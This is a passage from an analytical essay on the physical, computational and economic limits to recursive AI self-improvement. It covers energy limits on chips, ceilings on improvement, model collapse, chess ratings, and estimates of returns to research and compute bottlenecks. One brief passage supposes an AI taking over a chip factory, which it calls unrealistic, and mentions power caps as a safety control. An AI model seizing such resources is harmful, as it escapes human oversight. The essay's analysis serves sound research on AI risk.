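| 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 350,000 times |

Landauer's formula also limits the brain, whose 20 watts can power at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second at body temperature. Unless the brain computes reversibly, Rose's "many orders of magnitude" can mean at most about six above Horgan's estimate. Even this comparison is loose, since a signal at a synapse may be equivalent to more or less than one multiplication on a chip.

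The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which shows that physics does not require human-level thought to use much energy. At that efficiency, a one-gigawatt data centre could run 50 million human-level minds. The brain does not show that silicon can match it, and the 20-watt figure leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution behind its design, as well as the body and teachers that every brain depends on. There is also no reason to think that evolution reached the best possible design, since brains have to grow from a single cell, fit through the birth canal and run on food.

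*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that physical limits will take hold at roughly the human level of knowledge, give or take a factor of ten. It argues that Moore's law is slowing, and quotes the head of Intel as saying in 2015 that each new generation took closer to two and a half years than two. This slowdown is real, and it reduces ten years of growth from a factor of 32 to a factor of 16. But it is evidence of the pace of progress and very little evidence of where the limits lie, and there is no obvious reason for them to lie near human abilities.

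### How much better present chips could become

A nearer limit is the best that present chip technology can do. Ho and colleagues estimated it by adding up the energy that a single operation needs for switching transistors and for charging the wires between them:

E = Q_S N_T + C_L L N V²

The first term is the energy per switch (Q_S) times the number of transistors that switch (N_T). In the second term, C_L is the capacitance of each metre of wire, L is the average length of a wire, N is the number of wires charged, and V is the voltage. Each quantity has a range of plausible best values, and some of these ranges are very wide. An operation on 4-bit numbers might switch anywhere from 30 to 3,000 transistors, and each switch might take from 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules. If every quantity is at the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale, the transistors and the wires each use about 5 ×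 10⁻¹⁷ joules.

The energy used by wires is harder to reduce than the energy used by transistors. Transistors use less energy as they shrink, but the capacitance of a centimetre of wire has hardly changed since 2007. Spacing the wires further apart would lower it, but signals would then have further to travel. Shortening the wires requires smaller transistors, and an industry roadmap expects the spacing of transistor gates to fall only from 48 nanometres to 38 by 2037. Ho and colleagues take 2.5 nanometres as the most optimistic physical possibility.

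They drew many random combinations from these ranges, and the typical result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. A 16-bit multiplication takes about 16 times as much circuitry as a 4-bit one, so this is equivalent to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations of the kind in the H100 example, or 207 times the H100's efficiency. The standard deviation is a factor of about five in either direction, so gains of 40-fold and 1,000-fold are both quite plausible.

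At one doubling every 2.7 years, a 207-fold gain would take about 21 years from 2023. If AI helped with chip design, engineers might achieve it in ten. As Hawkins described, they would reach the same limit sooner. Chips more efficient than the H100 have already achieved part of this gain.

The estimate applies only to conventional digital chips. It excludes reversible logic, analogue computing, optical connections, carbon nanotubes and designs that compute inside the memory, any of which might raise the limit. By Horgan's figure for the brain, the best conventional chip, at 4-bit precision, would perform about nine times as many operations per joule as a brain. If the brain instead performs 10¹⁹ operations a second, the brain would be about a hundred times more efficient than the chip.

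Efficiency also sets a minimum price for computing, because even free chips would need electricity. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, and five years of electricity for it cost about $3,000. A training run of 10²⁹ 16-bit operations on H100s, with no idle time, would use about 20 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost $2 billion at ten cents each. To finish in 100 days, it would need a steady 8 gigawatts, the output of about eight large nuclear reactors. At the estimated efficiency limit for present technology, the same run would need 40 megawatts and about $10 million of electricity. A run a hundred times larger would need 4 gigawatts at that limit, and better chips of the same kind could not reduce the electricity bill.

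### Factories and power supply

*What are the limits of superintelligence?* describes making chips and connecting them to electricity as the practical bottleneck. It says it is unrealistic to expect an AI to take over a chip factory such as those of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, and that the AI would more likely earn money and buy hardware like any other customer.

Power sets an immediate limit on computing at a single site. The number of operations per second cannot exceed the power supply multiplied by the number of operations per joule, so a 100-megawatt site full of H100s can do at most 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations per second. Jafari and colleagues use limits on power, cooling and data transfer to derive upper bounds on how quickly an AI could improve. They suggest that operators could cap power as a safety measure. Better software could still get more out of each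 operation, so a cap's effect on capability depends on how far software can improve.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity. They think this share could rise a hundredfold, and that solar power on Earth could increase total energy capture another 3,000-fold. Together, these increases could give AI about 300,000 times as much power. Companies have built many data centres since that estimate, so part of the hundredfold rise has already happened.

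People use energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts. Multiplying that by the second factor, 3,000, gives about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet. Collecting that much would require a large part of the Earth's surface. Long before then, governments would have to decide how much land and electricity to give to computers.

Still, the reply to Hawkins would hold even if its estimates were wrong by a large factor. At Landauer's limit, with ten erased bits per operation, the sunlight striking the Earth could power about 6 × 10³⁶ operations a second. Eight billion brains, at 10¹⁶ operations a second each, perform 8 × 10²⁵, about 75 billion times fewer. If computers captured only a thousandth of the light and used 10,000 times the minimum energy per operation, they could still perform several thousand times as many operations as all human brains. Hawkins is right that a limit exists,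 but physics gives no reason to expect it near the human level. Transforming the solar system would take far more than computation, so this comparison doesn't show whether a machine could do it.

### Ceilings below the physical limits

An intelligence explosion could end long before it reached any of these limits. Ord lists six kinds of ceiling, which the table arranges from nearest to most remote. The order is approximate, because training data might run out before or after a given type of algorithm can no longer be improved.

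| Ceiling | Why improvement might stop there |
|---|---|
| The starting AI | It may have flaws that it cannot overcome by redesigning itself. |
| Training data | Many subjects have little data, especially skills that people cannot put into words. |
| The type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may make much poorer use of computing power than some other method. |
| The type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows. |
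| Available resources | The solar system has one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and expansion beyond it would be slow. |
| Intelligence itself | A perfect reasoner would still not know everything or be able to do everything. |

Ord notes that people sometimes assume an explosion would stop only at the last of these, and so describe its result as all-knowing or perfectly rational. Two explosions could end at different levels, for example if one began with a better type of algorithm. An AI stuck at one of the ceilings in the middle of the table might invent a method or material that raises that ceiling, but it might not if it has a flaw in the kind of thinking the invention requires.

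Davidson and colleagues try to measure the room for improvement in software, chip technology and chip production. Their unit is effective compute, which counts an improvement in software as if it were extra computing power. Software that needs half as many operations to reach the same result doubles effective compute.

| Source of improvement | Estimated headroom |
|---|---|
| Software | 10¹³ times |
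| Chip technology of the present kind | 10² times |
| All chip technology, up to Landauer's limit | 10⁶ times |
| Chip production, with energy captured on Earth | 10⁵ times |
| Chip production, with all the Sun's energy | 10¹⁴ times |

Software and chip technology up to Landauer's limit together give a factor of 10¹⁹. Adding chip production raises this to 10²⁴ with energy from the Earth, or 10³³ with the Sun's entire output.

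Software has more headroom than any other source on Earth, but its estimate is also the least certain. Davidson and colleagues start from the 10²⁴ operations that a human brain may perform while a person grows up. GPT-6 did not yet exist, so they extended the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and assumed that training it would take 10²⁹ operations. If a GPT-6 operation is as useful as a brain operation, human learning is 100,000 times more efficient than GPT-6's training. They then multiply this figure by between 10⁴ and 10¹², because even the brain is far from the best possible learner. People spend little of their lives in focused study, their learning material could be much better, and evolution searched blindly for the brain's design.

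Because of the first factor, using ten times as much computing power for training would raise the estimated headroom tenfold, even with no change in the software. The method makes sense only if the AI is about as capable as a person. It also treats the brain as an efficient learner without counting evolution, which supplied much of a child's inborn ability to learn. An AI may have to get some of that ability from training.

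The second factor is mostly judgement. Estimates range from 10⁴ to 10¹², a hundred-million-fold difference, and the headline figure for software is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying the possible gains from software by those from hardware also assumes that both can reach their limits together. Software suited to today's chips might gain little on very different ones. Davidson and colleagues call their work a "rough research note" and say that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reaches the limits.

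Their figures are still useful for comparing possibilities. A factor of 10¹³ is about 43 doublings. If software doubled in efficiency every year, the doublings would run out in about 43 years. If AI made them ten times as frequent, they would run out in a little over four. If the true headroom were only a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, the faster pace would last about one year.

### Operations are not intelligence

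These limits apply to computation, and none of them directly gives a maximum level of intelligence. Physics does imply some ceiling on what a computer of fixed size can achieve, because such a computer can run only a finite number of different programs, and one of them must do best on any given test. But nobody knows how to find the best program, or how much better it would be than present ones.

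Better methods can bring larger gains than any likely improvement in chips. Sorting a billion names by comparing every pair takes about 10¹⁸ steps. A good sorting algorithm takes about 3 × 10¹⁰ steps, or some 33 million times fewer. That is a bigger gain than going from an H100 to Landauer's limit. For some problems, though, the best method is already known, and for others no fast method may exist.

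The gain in capability that the physical headroom allows also depends on how strongly capability responds to computation. Suppose effective compute grows by the full factor of 10²⁴. Capability then rises a trillionfold if its elasticity with respect to effective compute is 0.5, but only about 250-fold if the elasticity is 0.1. Capability has no agreed unit, so neither figure means that a system would be that many times "more intelligent" than a person, but the difference between them shows how little can be concluded from the physical headroom alone.

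More computation might barely improve some abilities. Ord points out that much recent progress has come from training AI on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematical problems with known solutions. Many other tasks, such as judging whether a research question is worth asking, have no such check. He suggests that present methods might not produce an AI that surpasses people at these tasks, even with unlimited effective compute.

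## Limits on what more intelligence can achieve

Some problems would stay out of reach even with unlimited chips and energy. No program can solve every case of certain problems, and others take so many steps that extra computing barely helps. Some facts can be learned only by experiment. Any of these limits might stop an AI from designing a better AI, or only from designing a perfect one.

### Problems with no general solution

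In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could always do this. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D itself and does the opposite of what H predicts. D stops if H outputs "runs forever" and runs forever if H outputs "stops". H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist. Rice's theorem later extended this result to almost any question about what programs do. Therefore, no procedure can decide, for every possible AI program, whether that program would be better than the present one.

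*What are the limits of superintelligence?* argues that this does not prevent self-improvement, because an AI needs to analyse only the programs it is working on. A tool that can return "don't know" can still be right whenever it gives a definite answer, and software engineers already use such tools. If an AI cannot work out what a proposed design would do, it can drop that design and try another.

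Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. This limit would matter more for an AI that needed proof before changing itself. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed such a system on paper, the Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is worthwhile. It would miss every good change that it could not prove to be good. AI companies instead test new models, which doesn't require a proof, but tests can miss faults that may then pass to later models.

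Chen and colleagues describe a related result that a system stays within its present "computational layer" if it revises itself a finite number of times. Roughly, a computer that rewrites its own program is still a computer, so no amount of rewriting will let it solve Turing's problem. But the first chess programs and the best current ones belong to the same layer, so very large improvements are still possible within this limit.

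### Problems that take too many steps

The travelling-salesman problem asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a list once and returns to the start. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes. If one computer had just enough power to check them all, a computer a thousand times as powerful could check every route for at most 22 cities.

A better method, from 1962, takes about n²2ⁿ steps for n cities. With this method, a computer that can handle at most 30 cities could handle 39 if it were a thousand times more powerful. Switching from checking every route to this method helps much more than that extra power, at least for small problems. For 20 cities, the method needs about 400 million steps, while there are roughly 145 million times as many routes to check. Most computer scientists believe that no exact method is fast in every case, though nobody has proved it.

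These figures are for exact answers in the worst case. Real problems often have a structure that makes them easier, which is how researchers in 2006 were able to find the provably shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip. Computers can handle millions of cities if the route can be a few per cent longer than the shortest. Laying out circuits and allocating memory involve problems of similar difficulty, but engineers rarely need the perfect answer. Finding the best weights for a neural network is also intractable in general, yet ordinary training finds weights that work well.

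Approximation does not always help, since for some problems even a roughly right answer is intractable. For others, the best known method is already close to the best possible. Sorting a billion names by comparing them takes at least about 28 billion comparisons in the worst case, and good algorithms already come close to that, so a superintelligent programmer could improve on them very little. *What are the limits of superintelligence?* predicts that an AI would start from the best published algorithms, quickly improve a fair share of them, and then struggle to find further improvements. That is a guess, but a reasonable one for any task where people have already done most of the work.

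### Chaos and experiments

Better reasoning cannot make up for missing measurements, and this limits how far ahead an AI could forecast the weather. Weather is chaotic, which means that small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If forecast errors doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only 20 days. The real limit is probably tighter, because errors about small features such as single storms grow much faster. Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at around two weeks.

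Training a neural network is also somewhat chaotic, since two runs with different random starting points end with different weights. But the resulting models usually perform about equally well, so designers can predict how good a model will be without predicting any single weight. Similarly, climate scientists can predict that July will be warmer than January without forecasting the weather on a given day.

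Ord points out that even an optimal reasoner would have to do experiments to gain knowledge, and could still lose an unfair game. In chess, a perfect player with only a king loses to any competent player with a king and a queen.

More intelligence can reduce the number of experiments needed, but only down to a minimum. Suppose one of 1,000 components is faulty, and a single test can show whether a group contains the faulty one. Testing the components one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. Someone who thinks of testing half of them, then half of the remaining suspects, and so on, needs only about ten. No reasoner can reliably do better when each test has only two possible outcomes.

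AI research depends heavily on experiments because researchers can seldom predict from theory whether a new training method will work. Scarce computing power slows these experiments, but they still run at computer speed, while medical researchers have to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover. The need for experiments may therefore hold back the use of AI in medicine more than it holds back the design of AI.

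### Learning from its own output

An AI can produce unlimited training data by itself, but it is less clear whether it can learn anything new from that data. *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026) argues that a large language model (LLM) that learns only by imitating its own output has no direction in which to improve. If developers train a new model to match an old model's text, the new model can at best be a copy of the old one.

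In practice the copy is usually worse. An item that makes up one part in N of the old model's output has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of N items. If it is absent and the new model learns only from that sample, the item is lost for good. In Zenil's simplest model, each generation learns only from N samples of the one before, and the chance that two random outputs differ falls, on average, by a fraction 1/N per generation. With 1,000 samples, half of this diversity is gone after about 690 generations. Real training sets are far larger, which would make this effect very slow, but real models also add errors. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse, and have found that rare material disappears first.

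Chen and colleagues summarise Zenil's result as showing that such a model cannot keep improving without limit unless it has a continuing supply of outside information or a symbolic component, which builds explicit programs to explain the data. The paper's first version claimed that collapse is inevitable if the outside share of the training data shrinks towards zero. The revised version corrects this with a simple model:

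Q_(t+1) = α_t P + (1 − α_t) Q_t

P is the real distribution of the data, Q_t is the distribution the model has learned by generation t, and α_t is the share of outside data. Each generation multiplies the gap between P and Q_t by 1 − α_t. If the outside shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1 per cent of the gap is left after 99 generations, and it keeps closing even though the shares shrink towards zero. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the gap never falls below half its original size. Whether the gap closes depends on whether the shares add up to infinity. This calculation assumes that the model can learn any mixture perfectly, and it ignores sampling errors, which become negligible only if the number of samples grows fast enough.

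A more important assumption is that only the data determines what the next model learns. In the revised version of his paper, Zenil accepts that a Go program can improve by playing against itself, because the rules of the game determine who won. Similarly, a proof checker can reject a false proof however confident the model is, and timing a rewritten program can show whether it runs faster. In all three cases, the system can generate nearly all its own material and still get correction from outside. Such systems can improve without Zenil's symbolic component, at least at a narrow task. Chen and colleagues report that self-improvement has worked best where the check is most reliable, with formal verifiers at the high end of the range and a model's assessment of its own work at the low end.

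*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that collapse would affect even a system with a perfect understanding of its own design, because the information is missing from the data. This is true of a closed loop, but AI research is not closed, because a system that proposes a training method, tries it and measures the result learns something that was not in its earlier output. Zenil's argument therefore rules out endless improvement by imitation alone, which is only a small part of what people mean by recursive self-improvement.

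Self-improvement is harder, as Zenil says, when the standard of success also has to improve. The rules of Go never change, but an AI that directed its own research would have to decide which questions were worth asking. If it could check those decisions only against its own judgments, it might get better at choosing questions it rated highly without choosing better questions.

### Chess ratings and the choice of scale

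The computer scientist Ed Felten argued on the Princeton CITP blog in January 2018 that AI can improve, but that each gain will bring less than the last. His evidence came from chess. For more than 30 years, the Elo rating of the best programs rose in nearly a straight line, even though computing power grew exponentially and chess algorithms improved at a similar pace.

Felten suggested that designing machines might be like playing chess. If a designer's output rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence, he wrote, then intelligence at time T grows roughly as T log T. Intelligence would then grow by a factor of only about 2.2 between T = 1,000 and T = 2,000. He thought such diminishing returns "very plausible", but said nobody could know for sure.

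Ord's answer also applies to Thorstad's evidence from chess. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, with strength measured so that a player twice as strong as an opponent has two-to-one odds of winning. The table shows a program that gains 50 rating points a year, the historical rate Felten gives, while computing power grows by 60 per cent a year.

| Years | Elo rating | Strength compared with the start | Computing power compared with the start |
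|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2,500 | 18 | 110 |
| 20 | 3,000 | 316 | 12,000 |
| 30 | 3,500 | 5,600 | 1.3 million |

For the same games, the rating rises linearly while strength rises exponentially, by about 33 per cent a year. Strength still grows more slowly than computing power. If better algorithms contributed as much as better hardware, the elasticity of strength with respect to the two combined is about 0.3. This means that returns diminish, but much less sharply than if strength grew with the logarithm of those inputs.

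Felten replied to this objection in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He agreed that the two scales yield identical predictions, and that anyone can turn a straight line into an exponential curve by changing the scale. He preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI, and because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes that are each 200 points wide. But the officials wanted a convenient way to predict results and group players, and for that they didn't need to decide whether a grandmaster is 50 per cent better than a beginner or thousands of times better.

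The chess record also doesn't establish Felten's equation. He assumes that a designer of given skill adds a fixed amount of intelligence each year. If the designer adds a fixed percentage instead, intelligence, I, grows at a rate proportional to I log I, which is Ord's example of faster-than-exponential growth. The same thirty years of chess are compatible with both assumptions, though the first implies almost no acceleration and the second implies an explosion.

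Speed is different because it has a natural unit. A car at 200 km/h is twice as fast as a car at 100 km/h because it covers twice the distance in the same time, and plotting speed on a logarithmic scale would not change that. "Twice as intelligent" has no comparable meaning. IQ measures people relative to the rest of the population, so a score of 140 does not represent twice as much intelligence as a score of 70. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in comments on the blog of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, defends IQ for studying differences between people but considers it irrelevant to AI.

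In the comments on Felten's post, a reader, Sami Liedes, went further and argued that one can only rank players by ability, so any number attached to them is arbitrary. Felten accepted that this might be true of chess, but said that other tasks have a natural measure, such as the error rate in recognising images. Even then, the size of an improvement depends on how it is calculated. If a system goes from 90 to 99 per cent correct, and then to 99.9, its accuracy rises by nine percentage points and then by only 0.9, but its error rate falls tenfold each time.

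"Diminishing returns to intelligence" therefore means little without a measure of both intelligence and returns. The strength of a feedback loop, however, does not depend on how capability is measured. The core loop in the earlier example had elasticities of 0.5 (capability with respect to efficiency) and 0.6 (research speed with respect to capability), which multiply to 0.3. If capability is instead measured by the square of the old figure, the first elasticity doubles to 1, the second halves to 0.3, and the product is still 0.3. Efficiency and research speed have natural units (operations and time), so researchers can study how one affects the other without first agreeing on what intelligence is.

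### Whether human ability is a limit

Chess has a ceiling, because nobody can play better than perfectly. Felten cites research by Ken Regan that puts perfect play at a rating of about 3,600. At the time, the program Stockfish was rated around 3,400, and the highest rating any person has reached is 2,882. Human and computer ratings come from separate pools, so the comparison is rough, but a gap of about 520 points means the best human would score around 5 per cent against Stockfish. How close people can get to the ceiling depends on the game. Noughts and crosses is so simple that a child who has learned the right moves can draw every game against any opponent, so people are already at the ceiling there, while in chess it is well above the best human.

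Grace (2015) argues in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* that AI could take a long time to pass through the human range of intelligence, even if the brains of the slowest and cleverest people are nearly identical. Others commonly cite this similarity to argue that AI will pass through the range almost at once. Grace compares people to a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some can do hundreds of miles per hour and others barely move. Someone building a car might conclude from the yard that, once theirs reaches two miles per hour, it will soon be as fast as the rest. But the slow cars in the yard are fast cars with a broken part, such as a fuel tank. Repairing one takes an afternoon, whereas getting from the first slow car to a rocket car took about two centuries of design.

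Differences in human intelligence may be similar. If harmful mutations cause much of the variation, people would differ widely however hard it was to design a better brain, so the variation is little evidence of how hard that is. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) finds this explanation incomplete, because the distance from a mouse to an average person still seems immeasurably greater than that from an average person to Einstein. That may be so, but comparing the two distances again requires a scale for measuring intelligence.

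Chess supports Grace's claim about the pace of AI progress. Programs played at the level of ordinary amateurs in the late 1960s, but none beat the world champion in a match until 1997. They then kept improving at much the same rate, with no sign of a barrier at the human level. Grace's comparison concerns only how long AI takes to cross the human range, though it is sometimes taken as a reason to expect AI to stop at the human level. In a comment under the essay, she writes that AI far beyond human abilities is likely.

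One good reason AI might slow down near the human level is that a model that learns by imitating people has people as its target, just as a model that imitates itself can at best produce a copy. Go programs got past this limit because they could use the rules of the game to check which moves worked. An AI that never thought better than a person could still think faster. A simulated human mind running at 64 times normal speed would do a year's thinking in under six days, and *What are the limits of superintelligence?* suggests that such a mind might count as superintelligent.

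Mathematics is a harder test than a board game, though a computer can often check its answers too. Chen and colleagues cite FunSearch, a system in which a language model wrote programs and an automatic test scored them. FunSearch improved the known bounds for the cap set problem, which is to find the most points that can be chosen from a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. People had posed the problem, but nobody had found these answers, so the system could not have copied them.

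This is evidence against a general barrier at the human level, at least for problems whose answers a computer can check. Chen and colleagues find that when someone has to judge whether a result is new or important, AI systems produce more results than people can reliably verify.

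## Estimates from research data: returns, bottlenecks and loop strength

Loop strength has three factors: the return to research, the response of research effort to AI capability, and the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. Most available statistics concern the return to research, because companies and governments recorded their research spending long before AI could do research.

### Chips, crops and medicine

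In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity in several industries by dividing the growth rate of a technology by the number of researchers working on it. Good headcounts are rare, so they usually estimated that number by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, which gives the number of people the money could have hired.

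The 18-fold fall in semiconductor research productivity from 1971 to 2014 that Thorstad cites comes from "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. On one of the paper's measures, research effort to improve corn and soybean seed rose more than twentyfold in about four decades, while yields kept growing by about 1.5 per cent a year. The number of new drugs approved per researcher fell about fivefold between 1970 and 2014. Research productivity for cancer and heart disease, measured by years of life saved, is more erratic but mostly falls too.

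Bloom and his co-authors had to leave out some promising cases, including lighting, whose price history is well documented. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) quotes their explanation that better generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all made light cheaper, and that they did not know how to add up the research behind these improvements.

Research productivity can fall even when the return to research is high. The return is the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. With continuous compounding, transistor counts grew by about 35 per cent a year and research effort by 6.7 per cent, so the return was about 5. The same calculation for corn gives about 0.2.

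Chip progress still did not sustain its own acceleration, because a high return leads to self-improvement only if the technology also does the research.

### Returns in software

Erdil and colleagues studied the efficiency of the chess program Stockfish because its developers have published frequent updates since 2013. They estimated a return of about 0.83, which means that progress would gradually fade if AI took over all the work on chess programs and computing power stayed fixed.

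The estimate depends heavily on whose work counts as research effort. Suppose chess programs become 50 per cent more efficient each year. If only the people writing the leading programs count, and their number grows by 60 per cent a year, the return is 0.83. If everyone who works on game-playing software counts, and that group grows by 20 per cent a year, the return is 2.5. Erdil and colleagues warn that such differences are largest in young fields, where a small group of specialists can grow quickly.

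They also report that, in many practical cases, no measure of research effort explains the data significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. This is weak evidence that research is useless, because effort and technology both tend to rise fairly smoothly, which makes an effect hard to detect in a short record.

### How quickly AI algorithms improve

In AI, researchers disagree about both how fast the technology is improving and how fast research effort is growing. The table gives estimates of algorithmic progress used by Cunningham and colleagues and by Tadepalli in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). A threefold gain means the same result takes a third of the computing power a year later.

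| What researchers measured | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power to train language models to a fixed standard | 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold |
| The same, counting only gains that do not depend on a model's size | 2012–2023 | 1.1-fold |
| Computing power to train a model that matches GPT-2 | 2019–2026 | 2.5-fold |
| Computing power for a fixed accuracy in recognising images | from 2012 | 2.5-fold |
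| Computing power to run a model with a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold |
| All improvements to language models (two estimates) | – | 3.5-fold and 10-fold |

Several of these figures are close to three, but their margins of error are wide. The estimate in the top row is based on data from 231 language models, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.

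The 1.1-fold figure comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old model designs with and without individual improvements and extrapolated the results to the largest models. They could account for a gain of about 6,900-fold over eleven years. Changes that help large models more than small ones contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of only 2.6.

This matters because self-sustaining acceleration has to work with a fixed amount of computing power. If most improvements pay off only when companies train ever larger models, progress could be much slower without that growth. Cunningham and colleagues take the finding seriously but suggest that researchers may have looked for methods that suit large models because their employers kept buying more chips. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have had more reason to look for methods that suit small models,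 as university laboratories already do to some extent. We can't tell from past data how much they would have found.

Prices are an even rougher guide. The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Tadepalli uses a much lower figure for progress in algorithms, because prices also reflect better chips, companies' pricing decisions, and extra training that makes small models cheap to run.

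### How quickly research effort grows

OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year after it released ChatGPT in late 2022. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, put headcount growth across AI laboratories at about 2.4-fold a year. Their model implies 2.1-fold for researchers who work on software. Across the whole sector, research and engineering staff grew by only about 23 per cent a year.

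Tadepalli averages four estimates of algorithmic progress to get a continuous growth rate of 0.92 a year, or a 2.5-fold annual gain. Dividing this by 0.86, the growth rate of staff at leading laboratories, gives a return of 1.07, while using the growth rate of staff across the sector gives more than 4. If computing used for experiments also counts as research effort, the growth rate of effort rises to about 1.15 and the return falls to 0.8.

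Staff numbers at the leading laboratories are the relevant measure if each makes most of its own discoveries, but the wider sector is a better guide if they mostly adopt ideas from elsewhere. The growth rates also come from different years, which makes any ratio between them less reliable.

The next table compares published estimates, mostly as Tadepalli reports them. Three of the studies have not appeared here before: Eth and Davidson (2025), Davidson and Houlden (2025), and an article by Ho and Whitfill (2025) for the research group Epoch AI.

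| Source | Field | Central estimate of the return | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | – | 1–4 |

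Most of the central estimates of the return are above one, but only two of the ranges exclude values below one. The return would greatly affect the pace of progress after full automation. Suppose AI does all the research with a fixed stock of chips, the exponent λ for duplicated effort is 0.6, and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. With Davidson and Houlden's central return of 1.2, efficiency grows about a thousandfold in 7.5 years. The same growth takes less than four years at the top of their range and nearly six centuries at the bottom.

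### Whether researchers can replace computing power

We can infer little from these returns about a laboratory that gains millions of AI researchers but no extra chips for experiments. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, this shortage of chips is one of the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

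How serious the shortage would be depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above one, the two inputs are substitutes, and better planning or more carefully chosen experiments can make up for fewer chips. If σ is below one, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds back research. If σ is zero, adding researchers doesn't help unless the number of experiments also increases.

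The table shows how research effort changes when a laboratory multiplies its researchers but keeps its computing power fixed. It assumes the two inputs contribute equally at the start.

| Researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 1.8 times the effort | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 times | just under 2 | 100 | 2,550 |

With σ at 0.5, adding researchers can at most double research effort. The limit would be higher in a laboratory that started with plenty of computing power and few people. If computing power contributed only a tenth at the start, the limit would be ten times the original effort.

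Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, calculate when progress would sustain its own acceleration if AI could replace any human researcher. If computing power and researchers are substitutes, this happens when the return to research exceeds one. If σ is exactly one, the return must exceed one divided by researchers' share of research effort. If that share is one third, the return must exceed 3, which is higher than every central estimate in the table of returns. If the inputs are complements, acceleration requires each discovery to make later ones easier. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then have produced an explosion.

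### Four laboratories, two opposite answers

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu used 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. When researchers become more expensive relative to computing power, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy much more computing power per researcher.

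In their basic version, σ is 2.58, so a 10 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of computing power leads a company to use about 28 per cent more computing power per researcher. Computing power and researchers look like good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu's other version counts experiments instead of raw computing power. As companies train larger models, the experiments that test ideas at a realistic scale have to grow too. They therefore divide a company's research computing by the amount it uses to train its models. This gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero, so researchers and experiments look like almost perfect complements.

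The answers differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions. Suppose the price of computing power halves while the largest models come to need ten times as much of it. An arithmetic operation then costs half as much as before, but a full-scale experiment costs five times as much. Companies that buy far more operations therefore seem to be taking advantage of lower prices in the basic version, but paying more and more for experiments they cannot do without in the other.

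Accounting for the size of the largest models completely changed the basic version's estimate, which should not have happened if that version were correct. But the version that accounts for model size relies on weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for the ratio of research computing to training computing only for OpenAI in 2024, when it was reportedly one to three, and they applied it to every company in every year. In effect, they assumed that the number of full-scale experiments a company could run never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs they were studying.

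Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate suggesting that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10 per cent. A ratio that was wrong by the same factor everywhere would not affect σ, but a ratio that changed over time could.

Their sensitivity checks also leave room for doubt. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers the basic estimate to 1.49. Calculating the price of computing power differently lowers it to 0.89, which would make the inputs mild complements. The estimate for experiments stays near or below zero in every check. Either answer could be wrong because there are so few observations.

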